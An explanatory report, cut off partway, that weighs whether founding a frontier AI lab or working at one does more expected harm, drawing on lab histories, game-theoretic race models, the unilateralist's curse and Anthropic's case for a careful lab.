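# Founding a frontier AI lab or working in one: which does more harm, and who is responsible

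## Founders, employees and the two questions about them

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models, which can write, program, reason and answer questions on almost any subject. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. Several of their founders, and many people who have worked for them, think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and, in the worst case, end human life. People disagree about whether founding a lab or working in one does more harm, and about how much of that harm each person is responsible for.

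### What the labs build, and why it worries their builders

A lab's engineers make a model by training a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. They run it on vast amounts of text and other data, changing the weights until it predicts that data well, then train it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Much of the progress has come from using more data and computing power, according to *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. In November 2025, Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* put the cost of training one frontier-sized model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and soon perhaps a billion. A lab therefore needs rich backers early on, and usually something to sell. It also needs people. Google DeepMind had about 6,000 employees in 2025, and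 OpenAI has about 4,500 now.

OpenAI (2015) was already worried about where AI might lead when it announced its founding, before it had any products. It wrote that AI might in the extreme case match humans at virtually every intellectual task, and that it was "equally hard to imagine how much it could damage society" as how much it could help. The founders also wanted the technology spread widely. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the press release the same day, including the wish for AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The version on OpenAI's own site omits the word "safely".

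The usual case for alarm starts with alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what its makers want. 80,000 Hours judges that nobody has a method that will scale well enough to much more powerful systems, and that the laws and company policies meant to contain such systems could fail. Someone might also steal a model's weights, which are just a computer file, and use the model for their own purposes.

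Competing AI labs are under pressure to move faster and take less care, because care takes time and a rival might get ahead. Writers on AI safety call this pressure race dynamics. A person who founds a lab, or brings skill to an existing one, may therefore shorten the time everyone has to make the technology safe.

### From DeepMind to the "neolabs"

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in November 2010 to build general-purpose AI, with money from investors including Peter Thiel, Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn. Google bought it in 2014. OpenAI followed in December 2015 as a nonprofit. According to Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026), its founders presented it as an alternative to DeepMind because they feared that one tech giant would monopolise the technology.

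Late in 2020 a group formed around Dario Amodei, a senior research executive at OpenAI, and within weeks Amodei, his sister Daniela and nearly a dozen colleagues had left to start Anthropic, which dates from 2021. They gave safety as their reason. A Wall Street Journal account, republished by To Vima and based on interviews with current and former employees of both companies, also describes quarrels over power and credit. In a long memo from his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei contrasted "market companies", which hope to do good by selling products, with "public-good companies", which study the dangers of AI and try to deal with them. He thought the ideal mix was three parts public good to one part market.

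Musk had already left OpenAI in early 2018, after its other founders refused to give him more control. In March 2023 he founded xAI with eleven researchers, promising an AI that would be "maximally truth-seeking" instead of politically correct. xAI is now part of his rocket company, SpaceX. The older labs also reacted to the newer ones. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group in response to OpenAI's release of ChatGPT.

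People who leave these labs have kept founding companies. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and Mira Murati, formerly its chief technology officer, announced Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. The pace picked up in 2026. David Silver left Google DeepMind to run Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in April. Two researchers who had spent barely a year at Anthropic founded Mirendil, and Dina (2026), in *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI*, reported a valuation of $1 billion. In August Jeff Dean, for many years a leading figure in Google's AI research, founded Discovery Loop with three others. By December it had raised $1.2 billion from investors including Google's parent company, Alphabet, according to Dean (2026) in *Our Seed Round*.

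The press now calls such companies "neolabs". Whether they are frontier labs in the strict sense depends on what they build, and Ineffable had no product in September. But Ineffable's stated mission is superintelligence, and Discovery Loop already has AI agents working to improve its own models, so people are choosing between founding and joining this year.

### Who does what

In this report, a founder is someone whose decision, money or recruiting brought a lab into existence, whether or not they still run it. Sam Altman still runs OpenAI, and Dario Amodei still runs Anthropic. Suleyman left DeepMind for Google in 2019, later co-founded another AI company and now heads Microsoft's AI division. Legg stayed at DeepMind as a scientist. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding members, is now an employee of its rival Anthropic. He joined in May 2026, as the Chinese outlet 钛媒体 reported in *三天内连失两位传奇*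 (2026), and works on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model.

Funders supply the money. OpenAI's first donors, who included Musk, Thiel, Reid Hoffman and Amazon Web Services, pledged $1 billion, though the organisation expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the first few years. Musk's own contribution over those years came to $38 million, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). A backer who gives that much that early may well be a founder too, since the lab might not have got going without him. The same is unlikely to be true of each of the more than 200 individuals who put money into Discovery Loop.

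Early employees join while the organisation is small enough for one person to change what it does. Most later employees join an established structure, and what they contribute depends a good deal on their job. Capabilities work mainly makes AI models more powerful, through training bigger models, designing better architectures and improving the hardware. Safety work aims mainly to make models less dangerous. It includes research on alignment and on what goes on inside a model, writing the rules for releasing one, and protecting the weights from theft. Staff in sales, marketing, design or communications do neither kind of work directly, but they help the company grow.

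Capabilities research and safety research overlap more than their names suggest. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began as an alignment technique. People rate a model's answers, and training steers the model towards the answers they prefer. The technique also made models far more useful, and 80,000 Hours suggests that this arguably sped up the whole field.

The line between a founder and an early employee is just as hard to draw. OpenAI's 2015 announcement listed two co-chairs (Altman and Musk), a research director (Sutskever), a chief technology officer (Greg Brockman), seven other "founding members", and five advisers, including the prominent AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Dario Amodei was not on the list. Brockman had tried and failed to recruit him for the founding team, and Amodei joined only in mid-2016. He went on to lead the teams that launched GPT-2 and GPT-3, the forerunners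 of ChatGPT, and by 2019 Altman was promising him the same publicity as the cofounders Brockman and Sutskever. Although he was formally an employee, he arguably had more effect on what OpenAI became than most of the people who were there on the first day.

People can also be called cofounders without having founded the company. Ineffable Intelligence took on six new people as "cofounders" in September 2026, about ten months after it was set up. Constantin (2026), in *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it*, objected that they had not founded the company. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, found in the British company register that Geordie Rose, an entrepreneur and friend of Silver's, had set the company up in November 2025. Silver became a director only in January 2026, and does not consider Rose a cofounder. Discovery Loop has four founders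 and a "founding team" of 43.

It seems better to ignore titles and decide who counts as a founder by what each person's decision, money or recruiting did. By that test, Silver founded Ineffable, the six newcomers did not, and Rose has a stronger claim to being a founder than the company acknowledges. Some people will remain borderline cases, and the arguments about founders and staff will both partly apply to them.

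### Harm and responsibility

The dispute involves two questions, and people often answer one while believing they have answered the other. The first is which act does more expected harm, meaning the sum of the possible harms, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a catastrophe would kill a billion people. If founding a certain lab raises the chance of it by one in a thousand, the expected harm is a million deaths. If taking a job there raises the chance by one in a million, the expected harm is a thousand deaths. These numbers are invented, and the true ones could be negative, since a person might make the catastrophe less likely. The question is also ambiguous, because it could compare a founder with one employee or the founders with the whole workforce. In this example, a staff of 4,500 such employees would account for 4.5 million expected deaths, more than the founder, if their contributions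 simply add up.

Such a calculation counts a person's counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happens if they act and what would have happened otherwise. That impact depends heavily on replaceability, the extent to which someone else would have done the same thing. If an equally good engineer would have taken the job, the one who took it changed little. Founders can likewise argue that someone else would have started a similar lab.

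Founders face a further difficulty because they can start a company without anyone else's agreement. If ten people could each found the same lab, and nine judge that it would do harm but the tenth is more hopeful, the lab still gets founded. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. When many people can each take an action alone, the person who takes it tends to be the one who most overrates it.

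The other question is who is responsible, which can mean at least three things here. A person is causally responsible for an outcome if something they did or failed to do helped bring it about. A person is to blame if it is fair to hold the outcome or the risk against them, which depends on what they knew or should have known, what they intended, and how free they were to do otherwise. Forward-looking responsibility is what a person is now obliged to do about a harm or a risk, regardless of how their past conduct is judged.

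Causing harm, deserving blame and having forward-looking responsibility are different things, as an example from a dinner party shows. A cook knows that one guest has a nut allergy and checks every packet, but serves a sauce that contains nuts because the manufacturer printed the wrong label. The guest ends up in hospital. The cook caused serious harm but deserves little or no blame. Another cook, with the same guest, does not read the labels, and by luck the sauce is free of nuts. Nobody is hurt, but the careless cook is the one to blame. Forward-looking responsibility may fall on someone who played no part in causing the harm. If a neighbour at the table has an adrenaline pen, they ought to use it.

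No AI catastrophe has happened, so the argument is about risks, and the best estimate of a risk can differ from what the person taking it believed. A founder might study the question honestly, conclude that a new lab would make the world safer, and be wrong. The expected harm would then be large, but the founder might deserve only modest blame. An engineer might be sure that the work is reckless and do it for the salary, knowing that a hundred others would take the job. That engineer may add almost nothing to the danger and still deserve more blame than the founder.

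Employees of a large organisation mostly contribute to decisions that other people take. If they share any guilt, it is through complicity, which is responsibility for contributing to a wrong that is mainly the work of others. When thousands of people contribute, each can point to the rest, and it becomes difficult to hold anyone responsible for the outcome. This difficulty is called the problem of many hands.

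Opinion on founders and employees divides into roughly four camps. Some hold that founding a lab is worse, because a founder adds a new competitor to the race while a typical employee does work that someone else might well have done. Others answer that founding a careful lab can be the better choice, because powerful AI is coming anyway and it is safer if cautious people are among those building it. A third camp holds employees responsible too, because no lab can run without skilled staff and anyone who knowingly contributes their skill shares responsibility for what the lab does. A fourth camp thinks a person's particular job matters more than whether they founded the lab or joined it, since one person may make models more powerful while a colleague works on making them less dangerous.

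## The view that founding a lab is the graver act

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue at length that advanced AI could kill everyone, thinks OpenAI's founders did more harm by launching it than they could ever make up for. In 2021 he wrote on Twitter that nobody involved in the launch had done anything else as important, and that the net impact of their lives was their contribution to the damage, "plus a rounding error". He had Elon Musk particularly in mind, and complained that a "nascent spirit of cooperation" among people working on AI had been lost. In *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*, a discussion of these remarks on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that the remarks made founding one AI company more important than privatising spaceflight. Another replied that Yudkowsky does consider it more important, because rockets hardly change humanity's chances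 of survival.

The charge applies to everyone involved in launching OpenAI, including Musk, Altman, and some of the first employees and donors. It does not apply to an engineer who joined in 2024, when the lab already existed and had a handful of rivals at the frontier.

One forum commenter made a milder complaint about Anthropic, describing its plan as doing a lot of capabilities research, earning a say in decisions for when AI gets dangerous, and then behaving better than the others. The commenter thought the plan might work but relied heavily on trusting Anthropic's leaders. Without that trust, the commenter argued, Anthropic had only added another competitor to an arms race.

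### What a new lab sets in motion

A lab that is alone at the frontier can slow down whenever it likes, but two labs have to agree to slow down, and each has to trust the other to keep its word. With five labs, that trust has to hold across ten pairs of rivals. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion blamed OpenAI for creating this problem by giving the world two leading labs instead of one, but thought others would probably have appeared before the most dangerous period anyway. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Someone asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he said, "I think so." Dario Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

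A founder also brings in money and people. Ineffable Intelligence and Discovery Loop together raised over $2 billion this year. The money and people add to expected harm only if they would otherwise have gone into something other than AI development. Some of the investors would have backed another AI company, and a researcher who leaves Google for a startup was already doing capabilities work.

New labs also lead to more new labs, as OpenAI led to Anthropic, xAI and others. The expected harm of founding OpenAI includes whatever harm it made more likely by leading to these labs. It is harder to blame OpenAI's founders for that harm, since Anthropic's founders, for example, chose to start a lab and could have worked on something else.

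Finally, the founders set a direction for everyone they hire later. OpenAI began with a strong commitment to sharing its work. Critics in the LessWrong discussion argued that this taught the field to disapprove of labs that kept their research private, which would make it harder for labs to withhold research once it became dangerous. OpenAI also published its early GPT models and its work on scaling laws, which describe how models improve with more data and computing power. According to one critic, this showed other companies what to build and investors what to fund. OpenAI has since become much more secretive, but the critic thought the harm had already been done.

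### How far OpenAI sped AI up

Several people in the same discussion doubted that OpenAI had destroyed much. One thought the cooperation would not have lasted from 2015 to 2021 in any case. Another had long regarded AI as an out-of-control race in which nobody knew all the competitors, and asked why OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 was a worse escalation than AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a world-class Go player in 2016.

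A former OpenAI researcher, writing before GPT-4 came out, thought OpenAI had sped AI up and had not taken the cost seriously enough, even though many of its own staff objected. But the researcher also thought that people on LessWrong had greatly overestimated the effect, and that it probably did not outweigh everything else OpenAI had done, good or bad. Many people at OpenAI believed that progress came mostly from better hardware and research elsewhere, and that who built advanced AI mattered more than when it was built.

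They also argued that going faster was safer. If AI research goes slowly while chips keep improving, developers will have spare computing power when a later breakthrough comes, and will be able to scale it up very suddenly. People in the field call this a hardware overhang. The former researcher thought the effect was real, and that avoiding it was probably worth more than the extra work the small safety community of the time would have done with a few more years. But going faster also left that community less time to grow, which was a larger loss. The researcher concluded that the argument for speed had been wrong all along, and that people at OpenAI had believed it partly because it suited them.

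The products may also have done some good. *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023) argues that OpenAI has, on balance, reduced the risk of extinction, mainly by releasing systems useful enough to attract attention and flawed enough to worry people, which let the public discuss AI in concrete terms.

How much a year's acceleration matters depends on whom one counts. About 1% of people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent most of those deaths, and getting it a year sooner lowered humanity's chance of survival by less than one percentage point, someone who cared only about people now alive might welcome the acceleration. Extinction is a far greater loss to someone who also cares about future generations, as most people on Yudkowsky's side do.

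Nobody has measured the acceleration well, and the former insider's estimate seems more careful than Yudkowsky's. But a founder can do harm without speeding up AI. If a new lab makes its rivals less careful, the technology may arrive on the same date but be more dangerous.

### A race with one more team

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a small mathematical model of this effect. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety precautions s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is a success with probability s and a disaster with probability 1 − s.

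Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e measures enmity, from 0 for a team that does not mind who wins to 1 for a team that finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum μ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. When μ is small, a mediocre team can overtake a brilliant one just by taking more risks.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. In equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice, all n teams choose the same level of precautions, s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Now suppose one team cuts its precautions by a tiny amount ε.

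- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning gives it s on average, and losing to an equally careful rival gives it s(1 − e), so winning is worth se more than losing. The expected gain is εse/μ.
- In the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.

Teams stop cutting precautions when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

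s = μ/(ne),

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than that. With μ = 1 and e = 0.5, two teams take full precautions. Three teams choose s = 2/3, so the risk of disaster is 1/3. A fourth team raises the risk to 1/2. With more rivals, each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by making its own AI dangerous, but it gains as much as before from a little extra speed.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. For the same μ and e, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

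| Number of teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| 4 | 50% | 68% | 61% |
| 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In the model, each new team raises the risk, but by less than the one before. If the model is roughly right, whoever founds the third lab does much more harm than whoever founds the tenth. That counts against the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic more than against the founders of labs started this year.

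Adding teams raises the risk except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters enough. In that case, the weak teams take the risks, and a larger field makes the winner less likely to be weak, which outweighs the extra competition. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to three lowers the risk from 4.7% to 3.1%.

A founder changes the number of teams, n, while a new employee changes one team's capability. If no team knows any capability, even its own, the employee makes no difference to the risk, because all the teams are equally careful. If every team knows every capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by e, because at that level the runner-up gains nothing by cutting its own precautions enough to overtake. With e = 0.5, an employee who adds 0.01 to the leader's capability therefore lowers the risk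 by two percentage points, and one who adds 0.01 to the runner-up's raises it by the same amount.

On these figures, the founder of a fourth lab adds roughly 8 percentage points of risk when everyone knows all capabilities. To add as much, an employee would have to improve the runner-up by 0.04, or 4% of the range from the weakest possible team to the strongest. If the runner-up is near the top of that range and its 4,500 employees contribute equally, it would take about 180 of them to match the founder. One exceptional researcher might contribute as much as hundreds of average colleagues, so a few employees could do more harm than some founders. But if the leader and the runner-up hire at the same rate, the effects of their new employees cancel out, while nothing offsets the risk added by a new lab.

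The model leaves out some things that could change this result. It gives every team the same enmity and the same fear of disaster, so it cannot represent a founder who is more cautious than everyone else, the kind that defenders of careful labs have in mind. It includes no regulator, and its risk is the same whether powerful AI comes in two years or twenty. Ignoring timing makes employees look less harmful than they are, because the most obvious harm they do is to speed up the whole field.

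### What newer models change

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. In the model, when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, the industry puts more of it into speed. A new lab can therefore add to the danger even if all its money and staff come from other labs.

They also find that below a critical number of firms, each firm expects to gain from reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Above that number, firms keep racing even though they expect the result to be bad for them. Dziuda explained why in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic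 Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from investment theory, in which waiting is normally better when a mistake would be serious. In a race to AGI, the catastrophe is shared, so it doesn't affect a competitor's choice between moving first and moving second, which leaves only the fear of coming second to drive the decision.

The critical number also matters for employees. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. With few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because they spend part of the increase on safety. With many firms, it makes AGI more dangerous. If skilled staff count as a resource, which seems reasonable, then a founder who pushes the industry past the critical number also changes the effect of working at the other labs. Engineers who join any lab after that make AGI more dangerous, when they might have made it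 safer before.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds change over time. Its model runs from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to devote to capabilities research. The danger grows as AI becomes more capable and shrinks as safety knowledge builds up, so going slower gives safety research a chance to keep pace.

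A lab that considers slowing down by one more month compares the danger it would avoid with what it would lose. With N labs, it slows down only if the month reduces the industry's total hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here r is the monthly rate at which the lab discounts the future, κ is how much a month's head start improves its odds of winning the market, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. N multiplies r because each lab counts only its own share of the danger. The other term is the business that a fast lab takes from its rivals. With Gan's numbers, the reduction required for each month of delay is 5.0% with two labs, 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. If the labs jointly chose one rule that bound them all, 0.25% would be enough.

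With two labs, the dangerous period lasts about 28 months and the probability that it ends in catastrophe is 53%. With three labs it lasts 18 months and the probability is 75%, and with four or five it lasts less than 15 months and the probability is 81%. Under a common rule, it would last 69 months and the probability would be 6%. The absolute figures mean little, since Gan took the 18 months and 75% for three labs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The differences between the figures are more useful, and they fit the older model, in which the third lab does a great deal of harm, the fourth does some, and the fifth does none because by then every lab is already putting all the computing power it can into research.

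This result depends partly on how Gan calculates total risk. In the main version, a new lab changes only how the others behave. Another version also gives each lab a fixed amount of risk of its own. Labs may then slow down when a rival enters, but total risk still rises with each lab added, from one to five.

Gan's model also gives a rough idea of how little one employee changes the date. In the model, a lab that moves one more percentage point of its computing power into capabilities research finishes about three days sooner. Staff and computing power are different, but few employees can be worth as much to a lab as 1% of its computers.

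A regulator could make founders matter much less. In the main version of Gan's model, if one rule set the pace for all labs, the number of labs would have no effect on risk. Weaker rules would help less. If every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the risk with three labs would fall from 75% to 54%, but it would fall further if the labs did not respond by racing faster. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed in September 2026, provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. Anyone who founds a lab today therefore enters the kind of race in which, according to Gan, new labs do harm.

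The number of labs matters less in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where two firms watch each other and can stop at any time. Once the danger is high enough, each would rather stop, provided the other stops too. If each can see immediately when the other has stopped, they never go beyond a definite point, and the same reasoning applies to more than two firms. If each finds out only after a delay, each wants to stop second. If neither trusts the other to be rational, they race until a disaster happens.

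A new founder is one more person everybody else has to trust. Fudenberg and Koh don't calculate this, but suppose each rival independently has a 90% chance of being willing to stop. A lab with one rival can be 90% confident that the rival would stop. With three rivals, its confidence that all of them would stop falls to 73%, and with five, to 59%. A new lab also starts out behind, and *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) identifies falling behind as what pushes competitors into unsafe development.

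These models lead to different conclusions about whether OpenAI's early openness was a mistake. Armstrong and colleagues found that a race is safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Gan found that if all labs published their capabilities research immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow down as if bound by a common rule. In practice, labs publish late and withhold some results, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. A LessWrong commenter had defended openness on similar grounds, arguing that a lab that knows where its rivals are has less reason to rush, and that Russia and the United States needed ways to check on each other before they could reduce their nuclear weapons. So the charge that OpenAI's founders set a harmful direction is weaker than the charge that they added a competitor.

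### The most optimistic founder decides

A race model describes the effects of an extra lab, but it doesn't explain why someone who feared those effects would start one. The unilateralist's curse offers an explanation that doesn't require greed. Suppose that founding a lab would be harmful, and that each of 20 people who could found one has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it beneficial. If they judge independently, the chance that none of them makes this mistake is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one does is about 64%.

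Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, give the probability that somebody makes the mistake as 1 − (1 − p)^N, where each of N people makes it with probability p. Everyone in their model wants what is best for the world and is as likely to underestimate the action's value as to overestimate it. If the action's harm equals the typical size of people's errors, four people are enough to make the chance that somebody goes ahead about a half.

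Their examples include the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction. He first decided to tell no one. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and told colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after deciding that he had overestimated the German threat. He had been free to start the work on his own judgment, but by the time he changed his mind many other people were involved, and it continued after he left.

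The 64% depends on the 20 people deciding independently, and potential founders of AI labs do not. They know each other, read the same arguments and have often worked in the same offices. If they all made the same errors, the chance of a mistake would be only 5%, but then all 20 would found a lab. The average number of labs founded by mistake is one in both cases. The number of labs matters because each additional one can do more harm, whereas Bostrom and colleagues mostly consider actions that need doing only once, such as publishing a secret.

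The model also assumes that the action is equally good or bad whoever does it. People who found a lab because they expect to run it more carefully than others reject that assumption. They may be right, but they may also overestimate their own carefulness, and those who rate it most highly are the most likely to go ahead.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a person in this position should imagine being the most optimistic of everyone who could act, and ask what the action would then be worth. In one version of their model, where the typical error is as large as the typical true value, two people should each go ahead only if their estimate is at least 0.54 times the typical error. With four people, the threshold rises to the typical error itself. Someone who cannot make this calculation could let the group decide. An earlier draft, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas,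 2013), recommends deferring to laws or customs where they would prevent the problem, and sums up the attitude as "comply in action, defy in thought". This advice is hard to apply to AI labs because no law or custom yet decides how many there should be.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues the opposite, and objects that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting. The theory allows for this view. If an action is beneficial, it helps to have many people who can take it, because one of them probably will even if the others are too cautious. So the curse cannot prove that founding a lab is harmful, but it does give founders a reason to distrust their own confidence. That reason gets stronger the more people had the same opportunity and turned it down.

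A founder cannot really act alone, because a frontier lab needs rich backers. But only a few investors have to say yes, and they mostly judge whether the lab will make money. If anything, this repeats the problem, since the most enthusiastic of many investors decide whether the lab gets funded.

A job applicant cannot join a lab without the employer's consent, so taking a single job is a much less unilateral act than founding a lab. But the employer is checking whether the applicant can do the work, and will not usually turn down a brilliant engineer because the work itself is dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues also point out that a veto can create the same problem in reverse. If a plan needs everyone to agree, the most pessimistic person can block it even when it is good. Similarly, a lab that is too suspicious of outsiders might turn away somebody who would have made it safer.

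A weaker form of the curse still affects who ends up working at a lab. Suppose 20,000 engineers are good enough to work at one, and 5% of them wrongly think that its work does more good than harm. That leaves 1,000 willing recruits, and the other 19,000 cannot stop the lab from hiring them. Its staff, like its founders, will then be more optimistic about AI than engineers in general. But a founder's mistake has a larger effect because it creates a new lab rather than adding one person to an existing one.

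## The view that founding a careful lab can be the better act

Anthropic's founders knew that another lab could make the AI race worse, but they started one because they expected a careful lab to do enough good to outweigh that harm. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic's statement of why it exists, warns that rapid AI progress could set off races in which companies or nations deploy untrustworthy AI systems.

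Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its model Claude to behave, contains a shorter version of the argument. Anthropic admits that it is building a technology it thinks may be one of the most dangerous in history, and calls this "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, Anthropic would rather have safety-focused labs at the frontier than leave it to developers who care less about safety.

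### The case for a careful lab

The argument starts from the claim that powerful AI will arrive whether or not any one group builds it. Anthropic's founders had seen the computing power used to train the largest models grow about tenfold a year. In 2019 several of them showed that models improve predictably with size and data. Models were already beginning to overcome some of the obstacles that might have stopped this progress, such as logical reasoning. The founders wrote that they might prefer the transition to take centuries, but they had to prepare for the one they expected.

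Even if they were right, a new lab could still bring the technology sooner or make its rivals less careful. The argument therefore needs something useful that a leading lab can do and outsiders can't. Anthropic's main answer is safety research. The most serious problems may appear only in models close to human ability, and researchers who have no such model cannot study them. Some safety methods also need a capable model to work. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of principles, and weak models do this badly. Researchers also need to know whether methods that work now will still work on larger models. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, someone has to produce convincing evidence of it, which Anthropic expects to require large models.

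A leading lab can also influence its rivals. Anthropic hopes for a "race to the top", in which a company that adopts better safeguards pressures the others to match them. Dario Amodei argues that safety techniques developed at the leading labs eventually spread to the rest, according to IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026).

Founding a lab has an advantage over joining one because a founder chooses the charter and board, while an employee works under the existing ones. Anthropic's founders made it a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit, and created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to appoint some of its directors. They also chose the first staff, who helped choose the rest. Amodei had been one of the most senior people at OpenAI and still could not get the kind of company he wanted there.

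A careful founder still has to make up for the competitive pressure the new lab puts on the others. Suppose the chance of disaster would be 50% without the new lab, and the added competition raises it to 55% if one of the existing labs wins the race. If the new lab has a one in four chance of winning, it lowers the overall risk only if its own AI is less than 35% likely to cause a disaster. With a one in ten chance, its AI has to be less than 5% likely to cause one. These numbers are invented, but a lab less likely to win needs a safer AI to lower the overall risk, so a lab that hopes to help by getting there first will be very anxious to stay near the front. A lab that helps by example doesn't have to win, because it cancels the harm done by its arrival if its policies spread and lower its rivals' risk by five percentage points.

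Anthropic did not claim to know how hard it would be to make AI safe. In its most optimistic scenario, existing methods are already nearly good enough. In its most pessimistic one, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, and Anthropic's task would be to prove this and raise the alarm. In a scenario close to the pessimistic one, the task might include halting AI progress while safety research caught up. The signs might appear suddenly and be hard to spot, so Anthropic said it should assume it could be in such a scenario until it had sufficient evidence otherwise. A careful lab helps much less in these scenarios if it won't stop when it finds evidence of the danger.

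### The world with Anthropic and without it

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaking organisation, and much of that time studying the risks of advanced AI. He joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he wrote that he felt worse when he imagined the AI landscape without Anthropic than with it.

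Carlsmith reasoned that frontier labs are unusually well placed to do certain useful things, and that Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. Such labs can set good standards for the industry, do alignment research on the newest models and publish it, and study and demonstrate frightening behaviour. They can switch to having AI do large amounts of alignment research when the time is right. They can also argue for regulation and pauses, explain the technical situation to the public and to governments, and "freak out" at the right moment. He thought these benefits outweighed the harm Anthropic does by adding to the race, though he was less sure than he would have liked.

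Outsiders can do much of this list too. Anyone can argue for a pause, and independent researchers have demonstrated plenty of alarming behaviour in models. A lab has more credibility, because it is speaking against its own commercial interest, and it has early access to the most capable models. Only a lab can devote its own computing power to safety research. Carlsmith was also wary of any case for Anthropic that depended on it crippling its business to do these things.

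Carlsmith also warned that the comparison has to include what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing if the company did not exist. Some might have stayed at OpenAI and made it more careful, or just faster. Others might have gone to nonprofits, universities or governments. He took seriously the complaint that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who worry about AI safety, which could encourage groupthink and make people reluctant to criticise the company. He counted this among the reasons Anthropic might do more harm than good. Nobody has worked out where the staff would have gone, so his comparison is an informed impression and can't settle the matter.

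The comparison also describes the world in 2025, when several other labs would have carried on if Anthropic had closed. The founders made their choice in 2020, when there were fewer competitors and a new one could change more, so a good reason to keep the lab open may not have justified founding it.

Carlsmith defends Anthropic but criticises what the labs are doing. He put the probability that the technology will destroy humanity's entire future in double digits, and thought Anthropic had a serious chance of causing that or playing an important part in it. He thought that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone, and that no lab had an adequate plan for superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. He did not think medical or economic benefits currently justified building it. The only viable justification, he thought, was that someone else might build it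 anyway.

If an enforceable agreement could stop everyone, Carlsmith would want Anthropic to stop too. Without one, he did not think Anthropic should shut down on its own, because some of its competitors seemed determined to go ahead regardless. But he thought a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race alone, and he wished he were more confident that it would do so.

### How one lab's safety policy spread

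The best evidence that a careful lab can improve its rivals comes from written safety policies. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of "if-then" commitments. If a model became capable enough to help someone make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter protections against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. It would pause development if it couldn't do so in time.

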